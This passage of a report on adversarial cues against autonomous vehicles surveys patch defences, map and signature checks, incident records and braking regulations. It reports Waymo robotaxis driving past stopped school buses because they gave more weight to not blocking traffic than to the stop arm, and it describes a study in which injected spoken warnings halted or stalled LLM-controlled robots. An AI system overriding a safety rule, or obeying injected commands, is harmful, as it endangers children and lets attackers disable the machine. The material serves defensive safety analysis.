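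Motion checks are less useful for road signs. A stop sign and a speed limit sign at the same spot move through the picture in the same way, so their motion can't show whether the camera has mistaken one for the other. Man and colleagues note that for signs, other researchers check fixed attributes such as colour, text and shape. Checks over time can still expose a sign that appears suddenly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) applied this idea to false cars in lidar data, comparing each detected object with what earlier movement predicted, and reported a 98% detection success rate. A similar check might catch a stop sign that flashes up on a billboard, but it would miss a poster that stays on its post. It could also flag a real sign that appears suddenly when a bus moves out of the way.

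### A guarantee against one small patch

A cleverer attacker might lower the success rates of the checks so far. A *certified defence* instead comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the answer. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied one such defence, PatchCleanser, to pictures of German road signs. The attacker may put one square patch, covering 2.4% of the picture, anywhere in it and fill the patch with any colours, but can't change anything else. On a 75-centimetre sign that filled the frame, the patch would be about 12 centimetres across.

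PatchCleanser hides parts of the picture and compares the answers:

1. The program makes 36 copies of the picture and covers a different square in each. The squares are large enough, and overlap enough, that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. The model labels every copy.
2. If all the labels agree, the program returns that label.
3. If they disagree, the program takes each copy with a minority label and covers a second square, trying every position in turn. If the minority label never changes, the program returns it. If no minority label passes this test, the program returns the majority label.

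The guarantee applies when the model labels the unpatched sign correctly under every combination of one or two squares, of which there are 666. If an attacker then adds a patch, the copy whose square covers the patch still gets the correct label, and keeps it whichever second square the program adds. A wrong minority label can't pass the same test, because one of the second squares will cover the patch and restore the correct label. The correct label therefore wins either as the majority or as the minority label that never changes. If all 36 labels agree, they are correct because one of them comes from the copy in which the patch is hidden.

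This works only if the model can read signs that are partly covered. Road signs are difficult because most of their meaning is in a small symbol in the middle. With the digits hidden, limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same. In a smaller network with ordinary training, covering one square near the edge led to an error rate of about 3%, while covering one at the centre led to a rate of 50% to 59%. None of the 651 speed limit signs in the test qualified for the guarantee.

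Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the models on signs with pairs of squares already covered, often near the centre. The results for the larger of their two networks show how much this helped:

| Result on 2,000 test signs | Ordinary training | Training with covered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signs read correctly, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Clean signs read correctly, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
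| Signs with a guarantee | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Patched signs read correctly, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Patched signs read correctly, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

The 60% is a lower bound on accuracy against any patch of this size, including one made by an attacker who knows the defence. The other 40% of signs have no guarantee, although many attacks on them would still fail. The 85.7% in the bottom row is weaker evidence, because those patches were designed to fool the undefended model. The protection also reduced accuracy on clean signs from 99.2% to 93.7%, so the car would misread about one clean sign in 16 instead of one in 125. That is a lot of accuracy to give up if planted patches are rare.

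PatchCleanser also needs a lot of computing power. At 20 frames a second, it must run at least 720 classifications per second for each sign in view, and more than 13,000 in the worst case. The study used digital patches and gave the classifier pictures already cropped to the sign, so it doesn't cover errors in finding the sign.

The program also needs the original picture and its correct label to establish the guarantee, and a car has neither when it meets a sign that may already carry a patch. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify such pictures, but its tests used general photographs. The patches tested in this field also tend to be small. *CertMask* (2025), for example, tests squares covering 1% to 3% of the picture in two of its three photograph collections. A guarantee for one small square does not cover several stickers spread across a sign or a thin ring around its edge.

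A whole fake sign falls even further outside the proof, which assumes that most of the picture is genuine and that hiding the right small part removes the attack. PatchCleanser can protect the reading of a sign, but it can't determine whether the sign should be there. If someone puts up a good replica of a stop sign, covering one square leaves the rest of it visible, so all 36 masked copies are likely to be labelled "stop", and the program would then accept that label.

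### What a stored map can add

A map may show which signs were there before the attacker arrived. To support this check, it must list each sign's type, position, direction and the date someone last confirmed it. When the camera detects a sign, the car looks for a matching entry nearby that faces the same way. As in the earlier calculation, a missing entry should lower trust in the sign but not automatically overrule the camera.

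A machine can also use maps to check whether a cue's message makes sense, even without proof of who placed it. Stored speed limits would have cast doubt on McAfee's altered sign, and stored lane directions would have cast doubt on Keen Lab's stickers.

Tests by Wang and colleagues on a car park roof showed that at least some production cars display signs that aren't on their maps. These cars respond to new signs at once, but their maps don't protect them from forged ones.

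Survey vehicles and road authorities' records can supply the initial list, and a company can keep it current with reports from customers' cars. It has to decide how many reports it needs before changing the map, which is the problem of confirmation delay on a longer timescale. Suppose it waits for ten reports. They would arrive in about half an hour on a road with 500 reporting cars a day, but would take five days on a lane with two a day.

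A half-second image on a billboard may never collect enough reports to be added to the map, but a poster that stays up for a week probably will. The map then lists the forgery as a known sign, possibly even after someone has taken the poster down. If all the cars use the same recognition model, their reports are also far from independent. A patch that hides a stop sign from one car may hide it from all of them, and the company could then delete a real sign from the map. Because a missed stop sign is usually worse than an unnecessary stop, deleting an entry should require stronger evidence than adding one, such as a human check of the pictures.

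A car can't simply prefer the map, because roadworks can make it out of date. The stored limit may be 100 km/h where a temporary sign sets it at 60, and the crew may have moved the lanes as well. If the car obeyed the lower limit whenever the two disagreed, an attacker could use a false sign to slow it down but not to speed it up. However, the car would drive too slowly where the map hadn't yet recorded a permanent increase, and the rule doesn't cover a temporary stop sign that is missing from the map.

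Road authorities can help by publishing their roadworks as data in a common format, such as the Work Zone Data Exchange in the United States or DATEX II in Europe. But a crew may start late, finish early or move a sign before anyone updates the record. A car should be more willing to accept an unlisted sign where roadworks have been announced, so a forger can use the same announcement to choose where to put a fake.

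### Messages that carry a signature

A road authority can also send a sign's message directly to cars. The ISO 19321 standard defines the data for this in-vehicle signage, including a code for the sign, the stretch of road where it applies and the period when it is valid. A transmitter beside the road, called a roadside unit, broadcasts the message, and cars can receive it before the sign comes into view.

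The roadside unit protects the message with a digital signature, which it calculates from the message and a secret key. The car checks the signature with a matching public key, which comes in a certificate that states what the sender may broadcast. If anyone changes a single digit of the speed limit, the check fails. In the European certificate system, the car traces the certificate back to a root authority on a common trust list. The car also checks the time and place in the message, because an attacker could otherwise record a genuine broadcast and replay it somewhere else.

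Verifying a message's signature is the only one of these checks that directly tests where the message came from. A forger can copy a stop sign from a photograph, but can't produce a valid signature without the key. Signed messages also help against hiding attacks, because stickers on a sign don't affect the radio broadcast.

A signature proves only that someone with an authorised key sent this exact message, not that the message is correct. An employee may enter the wrong limit, a crew may leave a transmitter on after the work ends, or an intruder may take over the control centre and use it to sign false instructions. A vehicle that receives a signed limit of 30 on an empty motorway therefore still needs to check it against the map and the camera.

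A missing signature does not prove that a sign is false either, because in 2026 most European cars still have no receiver and most roads have no transmitter. Volkswagen has fitted suitable radios to the Golf in Europe since 2019, and operators in Austria and Germany have put transmitters on some motorways and roadworks trailers. But ordinary junctions with stop signs, where a forged sign would be easy to place, are among the least likely places to have a transmitter.

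A missing broadcast is stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine signs broadcast. Suppose that 5% of genuine signs send a digitally signed broadcast and no planted signs do. The absence of a broadcast then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which hardly changes the odds that a sign is genuine. With 99% coverage, the ratio would be 0.01, and a missing broadcast would be strong evidence of a fake. Nassi and colleagues expected such communication to limit the opportunities for phantom attacks but not eliminate them.

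High coverage would give attackers a reason to jam the radio, because a car that distrusted every sign without a signed message could then ignore genuine ones. A road operator could reduce this danger by broadcasting a signed list of all the signs on a stretch of road. A car that received the list could distrust any sign that wasn't on it, but a car that received nothing would have to treat the check as unavailable and rely on its camera and map. Even a car with the list would need an exception for temporary signs, such as a stop sign that a police officer puts out after a crash.

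## What deployed vehicles show about reacting too readily and too slowly

Researchers mostly use recorded drives and simulations to estimate the drawbacks of a check. Complaints, recall reports and crash investigations provide other evidence, from cars on public roads. Most of these cases involve no attacker, but they are relevant because an appearing attack exploits a car's readiness to react, and many defences against it delay the car's reactions.

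### Teslas that braked on open roads

In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), the agency had received 354 complaints in nine months about these cars, which numbered roughly 416,000. Drivers said their cars had braked without warning at highway speed while cruise control or another assistance function was on, often several times in one trip.

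NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the closing file of an inquiry that lasted more than four years, covers 695,000 cars and 25,900 incidents. In a typical complaint, the car lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane. Losing 10 mph over three seconds is gentle braking, but losing 20 mph in one second is close to the hardest braking a car can manage. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes. NHTSA identified no collisions or injuries.

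The danger of such a false alarm depends on the vehicle behind. At 70 mph, a driver one second behind has a gap of 31 metres. If the car in front loses 20 mph over two seconds, the gap shrinks by about 9 metres, and then by another 9 metres every second until one of the drivers responds. An attentive driver can cope with that, but someone looking at a phone may not. NHTSA judged that the Teslas had not lost enough distance to cause a collision. It closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without any action by Tesla, but said the closure did not rule out a defect.

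The agency did not establish the cause. Some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021, but the timing is only weak evidence that the switch contributed. If it did, Tesla replaced the radar's false alarms with new ones. In early 2022, Tesla released two software updates meant to reduce the braking. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may explain much of that fall, though drivers may also have grown used to the braking and stopped reporting it.

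The number of reports is a poor measure of how often the cars braked. In a letter to Tesla on 4 May 2022, NHTSA (2022) cited 758 reports, more than double the figure from eleven weeks earlier. The agency later noted that complaints had risen around the time the inquiry opened and the press covered it. The starting figure is also uncertain, because the opening file lists 354 complaints and the closing file lists 314 for the same day. By the end, NHTSA had received 1,182 reports directly, while Tesla held 25,731, about 22 times as many.

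Emergency braking, which is separate from the functions in the Tesla inquiry, has also drawn complaints. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 69 reports connected with a September 2023 to December 2024 inquiry into inadvertent emergency braking.

### A burger sign and the moon

NHTSA did not establish what the Teslas had reacted to, but in a few other cases an owner's video shows the harmless object that the car misread. In a 2020 video, a Tesla identified a Burger King sign as a stop sign. In a 2021 video, a Tesla's display repeatedly showed the low, yellow moon as an amber traffic light.

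These videos are weaker evidence than an official file because one clip can't show how often an error occurs, but they show that ordinary objects can produce the same kind of false detection as an appearing attack. Some of the checks described earlier would probably have caught both errors. A map of traffic lights would have no entry for the moon, and a real light grows larger in the image as the car approaches, while the moon stays the same size.

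### Cones on robotaxis

In July 2023, activists from a group called Safe Street Rebel put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless Waymo and Cruise robotaxis in San Francisco. Each car stayed where it was, with its hazard lights flashing, until someone removed the cone. The activists were protesting against an expansion of the robotaxi services, which a state commission approved in August. Waymo called the tactic vandalism.

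This method requires no knowledge of the software and no pattern tuned to a recognition model. It is a borderline case of a planted cue because the activists touched the vehicle. A cone placed on the road in front of a car would clearly be one.

Cross-checking the sensors would not have helped, because the cone was really there. The cars' mistake, if it was one, was in how they interpreted it. A human driver would have got out and removed the cone, but a driverless car can't do that. It also can't safely ignore everything on its bonnet, since the next object might be a person. Stopping was therefore a sensible response to an unusual object, and the activists exploited it. The cars were only immobilised, but a stationary car can still endanger people if it blocks an ambulance.

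### Why official files rarely reveal an attack

The activists wanted publicity and explained on video what they were doing, so their intent was clear. Someone who projected a stop sign onto a wall for half a second would leave much less evidence. The driver would probably report that the car had braked for no reason, as thousands of Tesla drivers did. To recognise the attack, an investigator would need the camera's recording from that moment. If planted cues had caused 26 of the 25,900 Tesla incidents, or about one in a thousand, no one could tell from the totals.

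Vandalism is easier to recognise when someone touches the car. Uber, which tested self-driving cars until 2020, recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In two of them, a passing pedestrian vandalised a stopped car. In 25 others, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The totals don't show whether any of the cars hit from behind had first braked for a false cue, planted or not.

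The official files on the Teslas, Uber's fatal crash in 2018 and Waymo's school-bus recall attribute none of the events to a planted cue. But the investigators were looking for defects and the causes of a crash, not for attackers, so their findings leave open whether anyone has used a forged sign or a printed instruction against a car in traffic. Even a physical trace may not reveal intent, as the fallen stop sign in Florida showed.

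### One second in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was a modified Volvo with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

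Uber had given the system a confirmation delay, which it called *action suppression*. The NTSB report explains how it worked:

1. The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking.
2. It then held back its braking for one second. During that time it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. It gave the operator no alert at this stage.
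3. If the hazard was still there after one second and the permitted braking could prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed.
4. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it feared false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It criticised Uber for combining the delay with the rule in the fourth step and for having too few other safeguards.

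The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
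| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time Uber's system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road. Unlike CUSUM, which adds up evidence from frame to frame, the system in effect started again from zero with each new label. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators had reported encountering people who did.

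The system planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and action suppression began. It ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the system sounded its alert and began a plan to slow down. The operator took the wheel almost at the moment of impact, and the car hit the woman at about 39 mph.

Rough calculations from the recorded speeds suggest that removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash. When the delay began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have taken nearly 27 metres to stop the car, so there was no time left for any confirmation delay. If the car had braked at that rate immediately, it would still have hit the woman at just under 20 mph. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that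 limit, immediate braking would have slowed the car only to between 30 and 35 mph.

A correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have made far more difference. The system had detected her in time but could not predict where she was going. The car was still 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, and braking at about 3 metres per second squared would have stopped it in time. That is well below Uber's definition of emergency braking, so action suppression would not have started.

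Other safeguards had failed or were switched off. The Volvo's own emergency brake was inactive because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo simulated 20 ways the woman might have walked, assuming ideal sensors. Its brake avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked recordings of the remaining operators. The NTSB also cited Uber's inadequate safety culture and the woman's decision to cross in front of an approaching car, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs.

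After the crash, Uber gradually removed action suppression and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact. Uber also moved its radars to a different frequency so that the Volvo's emergency brake could stay on. The system began to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. This also helps defend against planted cues, because it improves the evidence without making the car wait longer.

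### A child behind a parked car

Sometimes a car has no time to wait. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near her school in Santa Monica, California. Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the child had minor injuries and that NHTSA had opened an investigation. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact.

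If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, it slowed over a little under 4 metres. At 17 mph, it would have travelled about that far in half a second, so if it had braked half a second later, it would have hit her at close to its original speed. Waymo's figures may change once NHTSA finishes its investigation, and its claim that an attentive human would have hit her at 14 mph comes from its own model. But a check that delays braking by half a second would do serious harm in a case like this, even if it rejected every projected image of a pedestrian.

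### Robotaxis that stopped for school buses and then drove on

In Texas, drivers who meet a school bus with flashing red lights must stop and stay stopped. The lights and the stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus, are messages, like a roadside stop sign. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus that had its stop arm out. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

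Waymo had programmed the cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, a car that had detected a school bus and was yielding to it could, after this change, wrongly conclude that it was blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

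Waymo's rule against blocking other vehicles was meant to prevent overcautious behaviour such as a robotaxi sitting still while a bus waits behind it. After the update, the rule caused cars to fail to obey stop arms. Better recognition of the stop arm would not necessarily have helped, because the car could recognise the signal and still give more weight to moving out of the way.

Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. It reported no collisions, but in a letter quoted in WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, the Austin school district described a car that passed a bus while a student was still in the road.

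The number of violations depends on who counted them and when. Waymo's recall report gives only the citations that it linked to the software fault. A November email from the regulator, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, passes on the district's count at that time, and Blad gives later totals from two districts:

| Source | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's recall report | 12 | Citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 |
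| Topka | 19 | Incidents in Austin up to November 2025 |
| Blad | 23 | Incidents in Austin up to January 2026 |
| Blad | 9 | Violations in Atlanta from May 2025 to January 2026 |

Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, which is why the district could document so many cases. An ordinary stop sign has no camera, so a robotaxi that ran one without hitting anything might never appear in a public record.

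Waymo has argued that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* quotes Waymo's safety chief citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin. That figure may fairly show the scale of the problem, but people encounter school buses far more often than Waymo's cars do, so a comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for both.

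The update did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and no one was hurt.

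In this case the cross-check caused the miss, because a trusted person's wrong answer overrode the car's correct response to the cue. Passing an active bus can kill a child, which is far worse than losing a minute behind an inactive one. Under the decision rule given earlier, the car should therefore have needed strong evidence before it moved, and one person's answer was not strong enough. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

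On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the update. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true, because a violation doesn't always lead to a citation and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

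Two other Waymo recalls involve cars that responded too weakly to a hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might detect a flooded lane on faster roads and slow down, but not stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that might drive at speed into motorway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they prioritised avoiding other hazards. A car with the wrong priorities can fail to respond properly to a genuine warning, even when its cameras read the warning correctly and no one has tampered with it.

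## How rules and designs set the balance between responsiveness and resistance

A designer might respond to cases like Waymo's by making a machine put every warning ahead of its task. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested how an attacker could exploit robots that readily obey warnings. The planted cue in their study is a sound rather than a sight, but the robot must still decide whether to obey it, as a car must at a doubtful stop sign.

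### False alerts that stop a robot

The experiment simulated a household robot run by a vision-language model. At each step the model received a picture of a room, the conversation so far, its current task and a transcript of nearby speech. It then chose one of 25 actions, such as picking something up, alerting a person or stopping. The researchers inserted short safety warnings into the transcript, as if a hidden loudspeaker had played them. They played no sound and used no physical robot, so the experiment tested only the model's decisions.

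The tests covered four models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Nano, InternVL3.5 38B and Qwen3-VL 32B) with 15 ordinary phrases in English or Chinese, repeating each single-phrase test 20 times. The robot's standing instructions came in seven versions, one that trusted audio and six that each added a defence. The table gives average rates across the four models for the five most effective phrases. "Any disruption" covers hard stops, needless alerts to a person, and turns in which the robot acknowledged the warning instead of getting on with its task.

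| Instruction to the robot | Hard stops | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Trust audio | 68% | 72% |
| Obey only the registered operator's voice | 58% | 70% |
| Check the warning against the picture | 31% | 50% |
| Slow down and ask the operator instead of stopping | 24% | 53% |
| Work through four checks before stopping | 22% | 42% |
| Distrust all audio | 12% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent warnings within five seconds | 9% | 41% |

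Every defence reduced hard stops on average, but total disruption fell much less. The averages also include failures. For example, checking warnings against the picture raised InternVL's hard stops from 45% to 71%.

The instruction to distrust audio cut total disruption from 64% to 22% on average in three of the four models. Steinberg and Gal's conclusion that defences change the form of the disruption but don't prevent it is therefore too strong, because the fourth model, Qwen, accounts for much of the effect. With the instruction, Qwen stopped in only 10% of trials but still failed to continue its task in 98%, mostly because it spent its turn acknowledging the warning. Steinberg and Gal attribute 31.5 percentage points of that failure rate to the attack, so the instruction left Qwen stalling in well over half of the trials even without an attack. Acknowledging a warning is also a mild disruption,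 since it delays the robot by one step unless the attacker keeps sending warnings.

More seriously, the instruction to distrust audio suppressed the robots' responses to real hazards. All four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine warnings.

### Why a false alert is hard to refuse

A true warning and a false one can consist of exactly the same words. The transcript then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no rule that uses only the words can accept the true warning and reject the false one. A filter that deleted words such as "stop" would also delete the shout of someone whose hand was caught in the machine. Telling the model to obey only a registered voice did little, because a transcript doesn't contain the sound of the voice.

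Other evidence can help a robot reject a false warning if the warning makes a claim that the robot can check. Averaged over all models and instructions, a report of a liquid spill stopped the robot in 2.4% of trials, probably because the camera showed a dry floor. A report of an overheating motor, which a camera cannot check, stopped it in 10.9%. A plain order to stop was the most effective phrase and stopped the robot in 33.9% of trials, as an order makes no factual claim that the picture could contradict.

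In a test with the six most effective phrases, a single warning stopped the robots in 62% of trials on average. Two different warnings raised this to 83%, while playing the same warning twice lowered it to 57%. In their written explanations, the models often treated different warnings as separate signs of one emergency. That would be good reasoning if the warnings came from independent sources, but here they all came from one attacker. The paper's headline rate of 98.3% also comes from this test, when Gemini received three different warnings. The paper's introduction attributes the figure to conversations over several turns, where hard stops peaked at 87%.

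Removing a model's safety training didn't solve the problem either. A version of Qwen without it stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. The weakness seems to come from the model's general tendency to follow instructions, although this test covered only one model.

Steinberg and Gal recommend checks outside the language model, such as verifying the speaker's voice before transcription or giving a separate safety circuit control of the brakes. They didn't test any of these. A motor thermometer could be used to check the claim about overheating, but it wouldn't help with a plain order from an unknown voice.

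### Speed limit signs in Europe

Regulators also decide how readily a machine should react, mainly through the tests it must pass before sale. Since July 2024 the European Union has required *intelligent speed assistance* in every new car. The system works out the speed limit from signs, map data or both, and alerts a driver who exceeds it.

According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, a system must show the correct limit over at least 90% of a test route of about 250 miles and display a new limit within two seconds of passing the sign. This gives the car a fairly generous amount of time to compare the sign with its map, since it can use the whole approach and another two seconds, or 28 metres at 50 km/h.

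Measuring accuracy by distance hides many errors. Suppose a 400-kilometre route has 100 changes of limit, and a car shows the wrong limit for the first 400 metres after 25 of them. It is wrong over only 10 kilometres, so it scores 97.5% by distance, although it misses a quarter of the changes. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, found a gap of this kind when it drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles:

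| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

Auto Express reports that the Tesla had trouble with LED signs and with country roads where its map data was poorer. Three cars can't represent the whole market, but all three were correct for more than 90% of the distance driven while misjudging between one in ten and one in four changes of limit. FleetPoint's *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform* adds that cars in the tests displayed limits that don't exist on British roads, such as 5 and 100 mph. Thatcham wants software to filter out such values. This would stop some accidental misreadings, but it wouldn't stop a forger who chose a limit that is used on British roads.

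The accuracy test rewards a car for reading real signs but doesn't penalize it for believing a planted one. A rule that put signs above maps would push designs further toward trusting signs. A draft of the EU regulation with edits by ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, stated that real signs should always take precedence over conflicting information. This makes sense at roadworks, where the map is often out of date. But a car that followed the wording literally could not use its map to reject a poster it had mistaken for a real sign.

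### Emergency braking in the United States

The American standard for automatic emergency braking includes tests for both kinds of error. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires cars to brake for vehicles ahead at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians between 10 and 73 km/h. In track tests, the car must not touch the target. It must stop behind a stationary vehicle from up to 80 km/h without help from the driver, and from up to 100 km/h when the driver brakes moderately. Some pedestrian tests are run in the dark.

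Two further tests check that the car doesn't brake when it shouldn't. In both, it travels at 80 km/h in daylight, with and without the driver braking:

- **Steel plate.** The car approaches a plate of the kind that covers holes at roadworks. It lies flat on the road and is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick.
- **Gap between vehicles.** The car drives between two stationary test vehicles that stand 4.5 metres apart.

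In either test, the system's braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to what the driver's braking would produce. The limit therefore allows gentle false alarms, such as the mildest braking that drivers typically described in the Tesla inquiry (about 0.15 g), but not the hardest (about 0.9 g).

The false-alarm tests cover much less than the braking tests. The plate and the parked cars are real objects, so a car that braked hard for every projected pedestrian could still pass. The test conditions also exclude rain, fog, driving towards a low sun, and overhead signs or bridges, although truck drivers have told regulators that the shadow of an overpass triggered their brakes. A few runs past two objects can't measure a rare error, such as braking wrongly once in a thousand encounters.

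The standard also bars carmakers from giving most drivers a switch to turn off emergency braking. This keeps the protection in place after an annoying false alarm, but it leaves those drivers unable to disable a badly tuned system.

NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024. That November, it granted parts of several petitions and corrected an error in a pedestrian test (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). An industry court challenge is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* on the law firm Nelson Mullins' blog.

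Most new cars have to comply with the automatic emergency braking rule from 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving this to September 2031. The agency still has to collect comments and issue a rule, although the headline of its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the change sound final. NHTSA's preliminary tests found that 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in poor light. It has also asked for data on false braking and its dangers. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay".

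This standard does not cover heavier trucks, but they show how serious a false alarm can be. According to the truckers' magazine Land Line, NHTSA opened an inquiry into certain Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints that they braked with no obstacle in the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane.

### Whether a forged sign is a safety or a security problem

Engineers usually handle safety and security under separate standards, and a planted cue belongs partly to each. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design can't cope with a situation, such as when a camera mistakes an ordinary advertisement for a stop sign. But the standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so the same mistake falls outside its scope if someone designed the advertisement to cause it.

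UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires carmakers to identify and manage risks throughout a vehicle's life. Its catalogue of threats focuses on software, networks and radio links, though it includes interference with sensors. Carmakers must also assess relevant risks outside the catalogue, which could include forged signs. But the regulation mostly governs how a company manages risk and sets no minimum level of resistance to planted cues. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, relies on Regulation 155 for protection against cyber threats.

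This division maklittle sense for a recognition model, because the model's error is the same whether or not anyone intended it. A carmaker could test its cars with planted signs under either heading, but each team might leave the task to the other. Since the official tests leave so much unspecified, the balance depends largely on the carmaker's own design.

### Limiting what one cue can cause

One principle is to limit what a cue can make the machine do until other evidence supports the cue. Intelligent speed assistance follows this principle. The European Commission describes it as a system that prompts the driver to slow down but leaves the driver in full control of the speed. If the system misreads a planted sign, the driver gets a wrong warning, but the car does not have to change speed. A misread sign has a larger effect when the carmaker connects the detected limit to cruise control,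 as in the Teslas that McAfee tested. A designer could keep most of the convenience by letting a sign lower the target speed automatically but having the driver confirm any large increase.

Even a wrong display can mislead, though. Johanna.be, a Belgian road safety group, tested Tesla's supervised self-driving system over about 400 kilometres in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), the car recognised signs for 30 km/h but often displayed a limit of 50. It exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches, averaging 44 km/h. The group campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, and its test didn't establish the cause of the errors. If the car gave stored data more weight than the sign, it was resisting a genuine cue.

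Drivers may also switch off a system that often gives wrong warnings. The EU has collected data on this under rules that require reports on the average time before drivers turn speed assistance off (European Union, 2023). A driverless car can't rely on human checks to the same extent, because no one inside is there to confirm a cue. It also has to make a full stop for a single unverified stop sign, since most real stop signs offer no better proof that they are genuine.

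### Easing off before braking hard

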